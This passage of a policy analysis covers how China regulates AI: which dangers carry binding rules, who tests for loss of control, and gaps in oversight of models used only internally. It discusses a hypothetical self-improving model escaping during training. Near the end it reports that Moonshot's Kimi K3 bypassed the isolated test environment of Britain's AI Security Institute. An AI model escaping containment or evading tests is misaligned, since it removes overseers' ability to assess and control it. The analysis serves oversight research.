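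Other decisions put speed before control. China did not pass the comprehensive AI law, and the AI Plus initiative pushed adoption harder. On 27 November 2026 the Hong Kong news service etnet reported draft data rules under which AI companies that had taken reasonable measures could avoid some or all liability for harmful output. The draft still forbids output that endangers national security or conflicts with mainstream values.

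Singer and Sheehan mainly treat regulation as something that tightens or loosens as a whole. Since 2025 officials have tightened it for some dangers and eased it for others, so it is more useful to know which danger they have in mind than how confident they feel. They also narrowed the companion rules between the draft and the final text at a time of confidence. Chinese regulators may simply ask for too much in their drafts and then listen to companies, whether or not they feel China is behind.

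### Which dangers bring binding rules

| Danger | Strongest measure so far | Can regulators stop a product because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political content | Binding rules, testing and registration | Yes |
| Deepfakes and unlabelled content | Binding rules | Yes |
| Misuse of personal data | National law | Yes |
| Emotional dependence and harm to minors | Binding rules and safety assessment | Yes |
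| Agents exceeding their authority | Guidelines, planned standards and voluntary pacts | In some high-risk sectors, once the standards exist |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | Governance frameworks, standards and research | No specific procedure |
| Help with biological weapons | Warnings in frameworks and standards | No specific test for models |

Regulators could perhaps use their general national security powers against the last two dangers, and China's Biosecurity Law governs dangerous laboratory work whether or not AI is involved. But a developer preparing a release knows what political questions its model has to answer acceptably, and has no comparable test for escape or weapons design.

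The difference partly reflects how easily officials can see the harm. A censor can read a forbidden answer, and a parent can complain about a chatbot. No runaway model is yet known to have damaged a Chinese city, and experts disagree about how to test for the danger. The Cyberspace Administration also had years of experience with online speech before chatbots appeared. The same pattern would appear if leaders cared more about speech than about models escaping control, so the pattern alone doesn't show how seriously they take loss of control.

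The rules also apply too late to address that danger. Registration begins when a company offers a service to the public, and Latham & Watkins thinks the companion rules probably exempt internal use and research as well. Z.AI could train a model to improve itself and use it privately for months without having to register it as a chatbot. If such a model escaped during training, it would do so before the political test.

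### Who tests for loss of control

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It brings together existing Chinese institutions, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim of strong government support credible. It can do research and represent China abroad, but it has no known power to inspect a model or delay its release. The British and American institutes also depend largely on developers' cooperation.

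Some Chinese laboratories do serious testing. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers that included deception, self-copying and biological misuse. None of the models crossed the researchers' red lines, but the researchers could not rule out that most had reached the lower warning level for biological and chemical risks. Regulators could use the results, but no one was required to act on them.

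Around the time of R1's release, sixteen companies made safety commitments similar to those international developers had made in Seoul in 2024. Reuters reports that China's standards let developers hire outside assessors and anticipate that researchers will audit open models. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission said it would set up systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Tang, 2026, *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*). Xi had asked for such systems 15 months earlier.

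It is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer or regulator has delayed or withheld a model for fear of losing control of it. Reuters mentions no such case in its account of China's preparations, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because Chinese regulators seldom explain their refusals and a company would have commercial reasons not to disclose such a problem.

In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. That was a reason to consider withholding the model, but Moonshot had already published its weights the month before. The publicly known delays to Chinese models have explanations other than safety. Baidu's chatbot had to wait for censors to approve it, and Singer and Sheehan thought DeepSeek's successor to R1 might be late because of a chip shortage.
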